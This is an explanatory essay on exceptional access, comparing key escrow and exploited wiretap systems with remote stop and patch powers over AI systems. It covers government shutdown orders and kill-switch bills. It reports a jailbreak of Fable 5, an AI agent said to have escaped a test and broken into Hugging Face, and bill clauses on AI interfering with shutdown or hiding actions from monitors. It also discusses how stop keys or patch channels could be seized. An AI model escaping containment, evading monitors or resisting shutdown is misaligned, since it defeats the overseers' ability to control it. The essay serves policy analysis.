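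Stefan Savage, who published a more detailed design that year, compared the manufacturer's unlocking key to the key it uses to sign software updates. He argued that phone owners already accept the risk that someone will steal the signing key, so they could accept a similar risk with the unlocking key. Green replied that a manufacturer signs updates perhaps once a month but would have to unlock phones far more often. Another critic, Riana Pfefferkorn, pointed out that more people would then need access to the unlocking key. As Monteiro relates, the National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) adds that an unlocking key opens a phone's contents at once, while a signing key only gives a thief the opportunity to attack. Savage proposed requiring several people to approve each use, and another researcher suggested unlocking phones only as often as the manufacturer issues updates.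 Monteiro thinks such a schedule would considerably weaken Green's objection. But Savage called his own work preliminary, and researchers on both sides agreed that no proposal was ready for billions of phones.

In a paper presented in March 2026, Monteiro, a legal scholar at Yale, accepts the security argument but thinks it cannot support the whole case against exceptional access, because it holds only until somebody designs a secure enough scheme. Several researchers are trying to design one. One design would make each decryption very expensive, and another would work only after the police had published information about the intercept in a public ledger. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Russia could not require messaging services to maintain the ability to decrypt, partly because the requirement endangered all users. Monteiro quotes a commentator who reads the judgment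 as leaving room for a technology without that danger.

Monteiro also shows that, if only security matters, a government could offset the risks of escrow by improving security elsewhere. Suppose a law required phones to store an escrowed passcode but banned the police from buying hacking tools, which exploit flaws that manufacturers have not yet repaired. The ban might shrink the market for such flaws enough to make phones safer overall. On the security argument alone, this law would count as a gain for privacy, although the state could now open any phone it seized. Monteiro doesn't claim that such a law would make phones safer overall, nor does he offer his own theory of privacy. His example shows that opponents of escrow also object to the state having the power to open phones, however well that power is guarded.

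### Stopping and patching compared with escrow

NVIDIA calls kill switches and built-in backdoors "single points of failure" and treats Clipper as a warning against both. In its post, the company says Clipper's flaws let malicious parties tamper with the software, which does not match what Blaze found. Advocates of controls on AI chips draw finer distinctions. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, also treats Clipper as a warning but recommends more research into on-chip security mechanisms. The Center for AI Safety, which is campaigning for chips that can verify their location, distinguishes a backdoor (hidden access) from a kill switch (remote deactivation).

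The objections to escrow apply unequally to the power to stop an AI system and the power to change it with a patch:

| Objection to escrow | Power to stop | Power to patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes past data | Does not apply | Applies to data the system still stores |
| Works without the user's knowledge | Does not apply | Applies unless someone checks what the patch does |
| Needs keys at all hours | Applies in part: uses are rare but may be urgent | Mostly does not apply |
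| Adds complexity | Applies, especially if the operator resists | Applies little where the system already accepts updates |
| Creates a target for attackers | Applies | Applies most strongly |
| Invites demands from several governments | Applies | Applies |

A thief who has stolen an escrow key can still read messages recorded before the key was replaced. Replacing a stolen stop key, however, prevents further shutdowns, provided the vendor has a secure way to make deployed machines reject the old key, which Red Hat lacked in 2008. Abelson and colleagues similarly argued in 1997 that nobody needs to recover a lost signing key, because its owner can revoke it and issue another.

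Escrow also removes what the 1997 paper calls the first line of defence, the vigilance of the key's owner. When an AI system stops, the operator notices, and the vendor and operator can rehearse a stop openly beforehand. Misuse of a patch is harder to spot, but it leaves evidence. Daniel Kahn Gillmor explained at the National Academies workshop that someone who steals a signing key has to deliver the forged signature to the victim, who can keep it and eventually discover the forgery, whereas a stolen decryption key lets the thief read intercepted messages without leaving a trace. Discovery may still come late, as it did for SolarWinds' customers, who had the malicious releases for months before anyone told them.

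Escrow keys would also be used many times a day. US courts reported 3,554 wiretaps in 2014, about ten a day, and Blaze imagined a national escrow system releasing keys every hour or even every 15 minutes. A vendor would probably stop or patch a system far less often, so it could keep the keys offline and require several approvals. These precautions work well for most patches, but even the two hours that the 1997 paper considered dangerously short could be too long for an urgent stop.

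Blaze's finding matters most for a stop that the operator doesn't want. Clipper had to enforce escrow on devices held by people who might want to evade it, and a single researcher found a way around the check. A stop mechanism on an unwilling operator's premises faces the same difficulty. The operator could also choose an open-weight model with no remote stop, just as criminals could choose encryption without escrow. But many operators will want a dangerous fault corrected. Escrow couldn't count on such cooperation, because telephone users had little reason to want a stranger to keep the key to their calls.

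Critics of escrow have generally considered a stolen decryption key worse than a stolen signing key. This makes sense for a phone, where the thief mainly wants the data, but the signing key is more dangerous for an AI system that controls equipment or acts on its own. Eric Rescorla warned the workshop that someone who could write to the control channel of an internet-connected device might cause physical harm, such as a fire. A malicious patch can do that and also copy out whatever the system reads from then on. Courts can also try to use a vendor's power to sign updates. In 2016 the FBI sought an order that would have made Apple sign software removing an iPhone's protection against repeated passcode guesses. A vendor that escrows no keys but can still sign updates therefore remains exposed to demands for access.

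Savage's comparison still partly holds here. If a system already accepts the vendor's updates, its operator runs this risk anyway, and sending corrections through the same channel adds little to it. Giving an isolated system a new remote channel for patches would add a great deal.

The vendor can make its keys a less valuable target by using a separate one for each customer, so that one stolen key cannot shut down hospitals in twenty countries. Separate keys do not protect against government orders, however. A government that can order a vendor to stop systems at home may demand the same for systems abroad, and other governments will make their own demands, as Britain did when it ordered Apple to disable a form of encrypted storage. Even if nobody could steal a stop key, a foreign operator would still depend on the vendor's government not to order its use.

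## Lawful-access systems that were exploited

Key escrow was never widely used, so its critics could only predict what would go wrong, but the wiretapping functions in telephone networks have a track record. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build networks that can carry out court-ordered surveillance, and many other countries have similar laws. The police don't need an escrowed key for this because an ordinary call crosses the company's network in a form the company can read, so its equipment can copy the call and send it to investigators.

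Intruders have misused wiretap functions and stolen the records those functions produce. Leaving the function out of the network would have stopped intruders who entered through it, but would only have limited what intruders could do or take if they broke in elsewhere and found it later.

### Athens, 2004 to 2005

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software in three telephone exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. For nearly seven months, it copied the calls of about 100 people to mobile phones that the eavesdroppers had registered. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony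 and technical documents.

Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the exchanges, supplied their wiretapping function in two parts. One ran inside the exchange and copied the calls. The other was an optional program that staff used to enter each warrant, and it kept a list of the taps they requested. An auditor could find taps that had no warrant by comparing this list with the taps running in the exchange. A routine upgrade in early 2003 installed the first part on Vodafone's exchanges, but Vodafone had not bought the second. The exchanges could therefore tap calls, but Vodafone had no normal way to order a tap or check for one. The intruders' software started taps directly and hid its list of numbers from Vodafone's staff.

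The eavesdroppers gave themselves away by accident when they updated their software on 24 January 2005 and the update stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and on 4 March Ericsson reported that it had found unauthorised software. Vodafone's chief executive ordered the software removed four days later, but technicians had already disabled it. Disabling it almost certainly warned the eavesdroppers before the police could locate their phones.

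Nobody has established who the intruders were. Few people knew how to program these exchanges, but many current and former staff of a Greek contractor had the skills, because it had developed much of the software for Ericsson over 15 years. Help from inside Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier, though Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of it. In 2015 the Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy, but a warrant does not prove involvement.

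Much of the evidence was lost. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days because the space was needed for billing data. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system and wiped their access logs, which had no backups. It later followed its usual schedule and destroyed the visitors' books for the period of the faulty update. Vodafone bought the missing management program in autumn 2005, and in December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority fined it €76 million.

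The intruders needed another way to install software on the exchanges before they could use the wiretap function, which then saved them from writing their own code for copying calls. They still wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code, so a group this skilled might have managed without the function, but with more work and more chances of making a mistake that would expose them.

### Salt Typhoon and the US wiretap systems

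Salt Typhoon is an industry name for a hacking group that the US government links to China. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), the group broke into around 80 communications companies in the United States and abroad, including AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile. The White House had confirmed nine US victims by the end of 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials believed the campaign had been under way for up to two years and had gone unnoticed for months.

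The FBI began investigating in the late spring of 2024. Jen Easterly, who then led the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), later said her agency had noticed the same intruders on federal networks before anyone connected them with the telephone companies. The ninth company discovered the intrusion only after checking its network against the government's published advice.

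On 13 November 2024, CISA (2024) and the FBI jointly stated that the group had stolen customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also said the group had copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. The press reported that the group had reached the communications of about 150 people.

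The court-ordered material is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can reveal which of its agents the FBI is watching. CALEA systems handle both ordinary criminal wiretaps and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act against foreign powers and people working for them. A senior FBI official declined to tell reporters which of the systems used for foreign intelligence orders had been reached by the intruders.

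The same official said the wiretap systems were not necessarily the first point of entry in all cases. At two of the companies, investigators found that the intruders had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. The public evidence for the order of events comes from those two companies, so the group may have entered through the wiretap system elsewhere. In The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*, officials call the wiretap system "one of several targets" and dispute earlier reports that it was the group's main interest.

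Some journalists have said that the group used the wiretap systems to spy on Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign, for example in Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). In their joint statement, however, the FBI and CISA listed the private communications separately from the court-ordered information and did not explain how the intruders had obtained either.

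Later findings suggest that the campaign would have been worthwhile to the attackers even without any wiretap system. In August 2025, CISA and its US and foreign partners published an advisory based on investigations in several countries (CISA, 2025). Its full text, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (IC3, 2025), lists government, transport, hotel and military networks as targets alongside telecommunications, and says the attackers focused on the large routers that carry traffic for whole companies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) added that the stolen data could help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world. The NSA linked the activity to three Chinese companies that supply the country's security ministry and army, but said the activity overlapped only partly with what the industry calls Salt Typhoon.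 China has generally denied such accusations.

The US response was uneven. The FBI had spent years asking for access to encrypted messages, but in December 2024 it recommended that Americans switch from ordinary text messages to end-to-end encrypted ones, as the privacy group EPIC recalls. It also helped publish security advice for telephone companies that month. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates those companies, ruled that CALEA itself required them to protect the data that wiretap systems expose. EPIC (2025) and other groups lobbied the FCC to keep the ruling. The FCC rescinded it that November by two votes to one, saying that the ruling was unlawful and that the companies had agreed to improve their security voluntarily.

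The intruders may never have left. In December 2024, officials could not say that they had removed the group, Salt Typhoon, and its members are still active. In November 2026, Microsoft named Salt Typhoon among the users of Artex, an open-source AI tool that hackers have adapted for attacks. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a congressional investigation, which reported that three Chinese state-owned firms kept equipment or connections in the United States. It also reported that one firm's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though this does not show that the firm took part.

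### The FBI's surveillance records, 2026

The FBI keeps copies of much of what it collects, and in early 2026 someone broke into a system that held some of them. On 17 February the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries from the system, which was unclassified. The Indiana Lawyer's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* quotes a notice to Congress that said the system contained the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace orders. These record which numbers a phone calls and which numbers call it, but not what anyone says. HSToday's *FBI Labels China-Linked Hack of Surveillance System a “Major Cyber Incident”* relays reports that the system was DCS-3000, part of the network the FBI uses to manage court-authorised surveillance.

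The breach exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to two people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW. A number does not always identify its owner, but it can help map a group of associates. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official, said that a foreign service could learn from such data whom to cut ties with or bring home.

It is not public how many people the breach affected or how long the intruders had been inside before February. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese connection, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that, according to the earlier notice to Congress, the intruders got past the FBI's controls through the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor. On 23 March, the Justice Department classified the breach as a "major incident",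 a legal category for breaches likely to harm national security or expose a large amount of personal data. It also began setting up a working group on cyber security.

Again, the access mechanism made the intrusion more valuable, but the intruders did not get in through it. No public account suggests that they could start a new tap. They took records of surveillance the FBI had already carried out, and any agency that collects such records has to store them somewhere.

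A second set of intrusions became public in December 2026. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that US officials had grown more confident that hackers linked to China had broken into three government systems using Artex, none of them a wiretap system. One was the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which police consult about wanted people and stolen property. The others were an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, and a system at the Agriculture Department.

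### Juniper's firewalls

A case at the network equipment maker Juniper shows how one party can take over a weakness that may have been meant for another, although the case involved no court orders or police interface. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had reviewed its own code and found unauthorised changes in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. One change gave administrator access to anyone who knew a certain password. Another let someone who recorded a customer's encrypted traffic read it.

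In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Stephen Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the second change. The firewalls generated the random numbers for their encryption keys with Dual EC, a method that the NSA had designed and NIST had standardised. Its output depends on a fixed value built into the software. Researchers at Microsoft had pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose this value could also hold a matching secret number and use it to predict the generator's output. Many cryptographers suspect that the NSA designed Dual EC with this in mind, although nobody has published the secret number that matches the standard's value.

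Juniper had used its own value in Dual EC and said that a second generator would disguise the output. Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming error made the firewalls skip the second generator. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's value with another, presumably one for which the intruder held the matching secret, and did not need to change the rest of the design. The replacement went unnoticed for about three years, and nobody knows how much traffic the intruder read. Juniper first restored its old value and then removed Dual EC.

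The intruder got in by altering the source code, as an attacker on any software company might. But because the firewalls used Dual EC, a very small change was enough to expose customers' traffic. Without Dual EC, the intruder would have had to add a weakness, which a programmer reading the code might have found more easily.

The public key that a deployed AI system uses to check commands has a similar role. An intruder who replaces it with their own can command the system in the vendor's place, however well the vendor guards its private key. Operators therefore have reason to check which key their system uses, as well as whether the signatures are valid.

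### Whether better security would have been enough

Defenders of lawful access make a serious argument for keeping it. Police use wiretaps and call records to investigate crimes, and removing the function from every network would end that use everywhere to prevent losses in a few. The intruders also exploited ordinary negligence. Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House cyber security official, said that companies running critical infrastructure were still not taking basic security measures. The Record reported that a single administrator account at one telephone company could reach more than 100,000 routers, so capturing that account gave access to the whole network. Neuberger wanted companies to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part could not reach the others.

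How far this reply succeeds depends on what would have happened under each remedy, which can only be estimated:

| Case | If the access function or records had not existed | If their security had been better |
|---|---|---|
| Athens | The eavesdroppers would have had to write their own tapping code | Regular audits from a separate computer might have exposed the taps |
| Salt Typhoon | The group could still have stolen call records, but not court-ordered information | Accounts with narrower powers might have kept the group away from the wiretap systems |
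| FBI, 2026 | The intruders would have found no surveillance records | Stricter controls on outside suppliers might have kept them out |

Removing the lawful-access function would have helped least against Salt Typhoon, because telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes. End-to-end encryption would have protected the content of calls, but not the records of who called whom, and it would also have blocked police wiretaps. Prevelakis and Spinellis make the same point about Athens, where encryption protected calls over the air but not inside Vodafone's network.

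Better security would be a difficult remedy. CALEA applies to every telephone company, so all of them have to be secure, and the nine US companies that were breached included some of the largest. The FBI also failed to protect the phone numbers of its own surveillance targets, despite having strong reasons to. An audit alone would probably not have caught the eavesdroppers in Athens, because their software could falsify what an exchange reported about itself. Prevelakis and Spinellis think, however, that Vodafone and Ericsson could have found the software months earlier by comparing the call records they had.

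The known cases are a minimum, and nobody knows how many others there are. A faulty update exposed the taps in Athens, which might otherwise have continued for years. This weakens the defence that these are few cases for thirty years of wiretap systems in many countries.

### Lessons for control over AI systems

A vendor might ship the same software to all its customers and switch off remote control for those who want an isolated system. Vodafone's exchanges were set up in much the same way, containing a function that its staff never used and no tool to record its use. An operator that does not want a remote stop is safer if the vendor leaves the code out than if it disables the code with a setting. Where the function has to stay, the vendor should supply the means of auditing it at the same time.

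Missing logs made it harder to investigate Athens and Salt Typhoon, and abnormal log entries prompted the investigation at the FBI. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend collecting logs on a separate monitoring computer with its own software. For a deployed AI system, that would mean recording each stop command and update on a machine that neither the model nor the control channel can alter. That machine then becomes sensitive too. A vendor that restricts or monitors particular users at a government's request accumulates a list of them, which a foreign intelligence service might want as much as it wanted the FBI's.

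Threshold approval protects a control channel only if it also covers administrators' commands, as the administrator account that reached 100,000 routers illustrates. Viasat lacked that coverage. Requiring approval from several people also makes each of them a target. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another breach, in which the stolen data shows which FBI employees work on electronic surveillance. AI vendors may therefore want to hide who their key holders are, whereas ICANN holds its key ceremonies in public so that outsiders can trust them.

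AI companies face some of the same attackers. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that the leading AI laboratories' security is at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. RAND intended level 3 to withstand criminal groups and insiders, but not the leading state hackers.

These cases are a weaker comparison for the power to stop a system, because the intruders all wanted information and took great care to avoid disrupting anything. The eavesdroppers in Athens could change the software of working telephone exchanges and might have been able to cut off calls across the city, but that would have ended their eavesdropping. Their behaviour is therefore little evidence of how often someone would try to seize a stop switch, and the attack on Viasat is a better guide. The Athens case is better evidence about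 malicious patches, because the operator's own technicians maintained the altered exchanges for months without noticing anything wrong.

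## Government orders to shut down or alter a system

The eavesdroppers in Athens had to write thousands of lines of code and hide them from Vodafone's technicians. A government can instead use compelled access, meaning any access or action that it forces from a vendor by legal order. Two disputes with Apple show how much governments have demanded through such orders, and in June 2026 a US order led to the shutdown of two AI models.

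### The 2016 order to Apple

On 2 December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one attacker's work iPhone but not its passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. Apple had already given the FBI the phone's iCloud backups, which the company could read, but the newest was from October.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI by supplying software that would switch off an iPhone's erase function and the delays between passcode guesses, and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The FBI could not use software of its own because iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions, in this case a search warrant. In 1977 the Supreme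 Court had used the same law to make a telephone company help the police record dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was, and whether the police could manage without help.

The judge tried to confine the software to one phone. The software would check the phone's unique identifier, and changing that identifier in the code would invalidate Apple's signature, so a stolen copy would have been of little use. Apple could also keep the phone and the software on its own premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely.

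These precautions did not address further orders. Apple estimated that the work for the first phone would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, and it expected prosecutors everywhere to send more phones. Manhattan's district attorney already had about 175 that he wanted opened. Apple also argued that Congress had never given courts the power to order such work, and that forcing a company to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech.

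No higher court settled the matter. On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drugs case because he thought Congress had declined to grant the power the government wanted. On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the Justice Department announced that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case.

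An AI vendor could face a similar demand to sign altered weights for one named customer. Tying the file to that customer's machines would protect everyone else, as it would have with the iPhone. But nobody else would receive a copy in which they might notice the change. Public logs of released software try to address this problem.

### The British notice

In December 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups, on the user's devices. Apple cannot read the backups of people who turn on this setting, so it could not hand them over as it did in the San Bernardino case.

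The British government used a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The home secretary issues the notice, a senior judge acting as a judicial commissioner has to approve it, and the company may not reveal it without permission. After the Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received a notice, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the setting.

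American officials objected that the demand covered Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But Britain issued a new order that September, according to the Financial Times. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new order covers only British users. Apple's first legal claim ended because circumstances had changed, and it brought a second in July 2026.

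The government wanted to keep even the existence of the first claim secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the court that hears such cases, refused in April 2025, but for another year and a half officials would neither confirm nor deny that there was a notice. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes a plan to hear a parallel case by campaign groups on "assumed facts", so that lawyers could argue in open court about a notice the government had not confirmed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the government had produced no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused any damage.

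The notice's content is still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had long helped the police lawfully and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new British users still could not turn the setting on as of 21 November. Those who already had it on would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had set no deadline.

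The secrecy also limited who could check the order. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress.

In 2016 the FBI wanted to use Apple's existing ability to sign software, while in the British case the government wanted Apple to regain an ability it had deliberately given up. An AI vendor that removes its own off switch to avoid such demands therefore can't be sure that the law won't make it restore one. Apple's users could at least see that the feature was gone, but if a vendor complied by quietly patching a model, its customers couldn't see the change.

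### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

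The directive did not restrict access for Americans, but Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), so it disabled both models for all customers that day. Stan (2026) writes in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this appears to have been the first time the US government forced a commercial AI product offline.

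#### What each side argued

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. It understood the real cause to be a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that researchers at Amazon had found in Fable 5.

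By Anthropic's account, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Outside testers and government bodies had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a method that bypassed them broadly. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, since no company can prevent every jailbreak. It still complied with the order, and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

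This account comes from the company under the order, and the government never published its evidence. The company's argument also doesn't fully answer the government's, because a jailbreak that adds little for an ordinary user might still worry officials if they believed a foreign intelligence service could build on it. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether officials had good reason to believe that.

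The legal route was unusual. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The same rules may not fit a hosted model, whose weights stay on the vendor's servers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

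In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress asked which laws the department had relied on and whether it had consulted other agencies as required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

#### How access returned

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He said he based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fortune reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5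 worldwide by the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government, including the department's AI testing centre, on a new classifier to screen requests to the model. Anthropic reported that this program blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocked a request, the company would notify the user and send the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. However, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, especially about foreign nationals.

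The directive only restricted access, but Anthropic changed its product before access returned. The change was a safeguard against hacking, and Anthropic described it openly. An official could use a shutdown in the same way to get a different change, such as one to what a model tells users about an election. Whoever can stop a system therefore has some power to alter it through the vendor's own engineers.

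Customers had no notice and no say. Many could switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept running, but anyone who had built a product around Fable 5 in its first three days had to redo the work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls might have kept the models available to Americans in June, but they would also leave AI companies holding citizenship records for millions of people, which intruders and governments might want.

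The government can sometimes restrict a system without issuing an order. In the same weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios. A company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal, and its customers may never learn what the government asked for.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Two days later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown.

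The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through an API, a hosted service or similar means, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days through CISA, its cybersecurity agency, and could revise who is covered.

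An order requires a "covered incident", which means one of four things happening outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
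- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director, decides whether such an incident has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary can then order any proportionate action, including a complete shutdown. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and notify users where it can. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

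The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not respond within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The secretary must report to Congress on each order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision or the secretary's report.

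The House has not passed the bill. In late November it was still with the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January.

The bill does not make clear how it would treat models outside the vendor's reach. It probably does not cover a company that only publishes weights for download, because such a company offers no hosted service. However, CISA would have to consider how companies release weights when it revised the definitions. The bill does not mention copies on a customer's isolated network, such as Claude on US military systems. If the rules covered these copies, the vendor would have to either stop supplying them or add a remote control channel to a system that the customer may have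 chosen because it lacked one.

### SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

Two years earlier, in August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required an off switch for some AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and a safety plan describing when it would do so.

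California's SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, the model itself and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. Earlier drafts alarmed publishers of open-weight models, who could not recall copies others had downloaded. The bill would also have required large computing centres to be able to shut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for one. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, contains no shutdown requirement.

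The EU AI Act of 2024 gives the operator one of its mechanisms for stopping an AI system. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or running power and water supplies, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. An attacker who captured the vendor would not automatically control a button in the operator's control room.

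A vendor that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the operators. National authorities can order the same steps, with a deadline of at most 15 working days, and can ban the system if the vendor does not act. Except in urgent cases, they normally have to give the vendor at least ten working days to respond before deciding. The procedure resembles the recall of a faulty appliance, and it would be slow against a model that was doing serious damage every hour.

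These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that the vendor of a general-purpose model like Claude or GPT restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a vendor that refuses. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

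### Whether governments should have the power

Supporters of a public shutdown power argue that vendors are reluctant to stop their own products when other people bear much of the harm. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut down a malfunctioning system. Requiring vendors to build that ability would help even if no government ever used it, because a vendor without it would have to work out during an emergency how to stop its product.

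Supporters of the Kill Switch Act can also point to the June directive. The US government already has ways to stop a model, and it used one without publishing its evidence or consulting other agencies. The bill would at least define the permitted reasons, require a report to Congress and allow a court to review the order. On Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had only done what a user asked and no harm had followed, so the jailbreak would probably not have counted as a covered incident. But an official who could not meet the bill's conditions could still use another route, such as an export-control letter.

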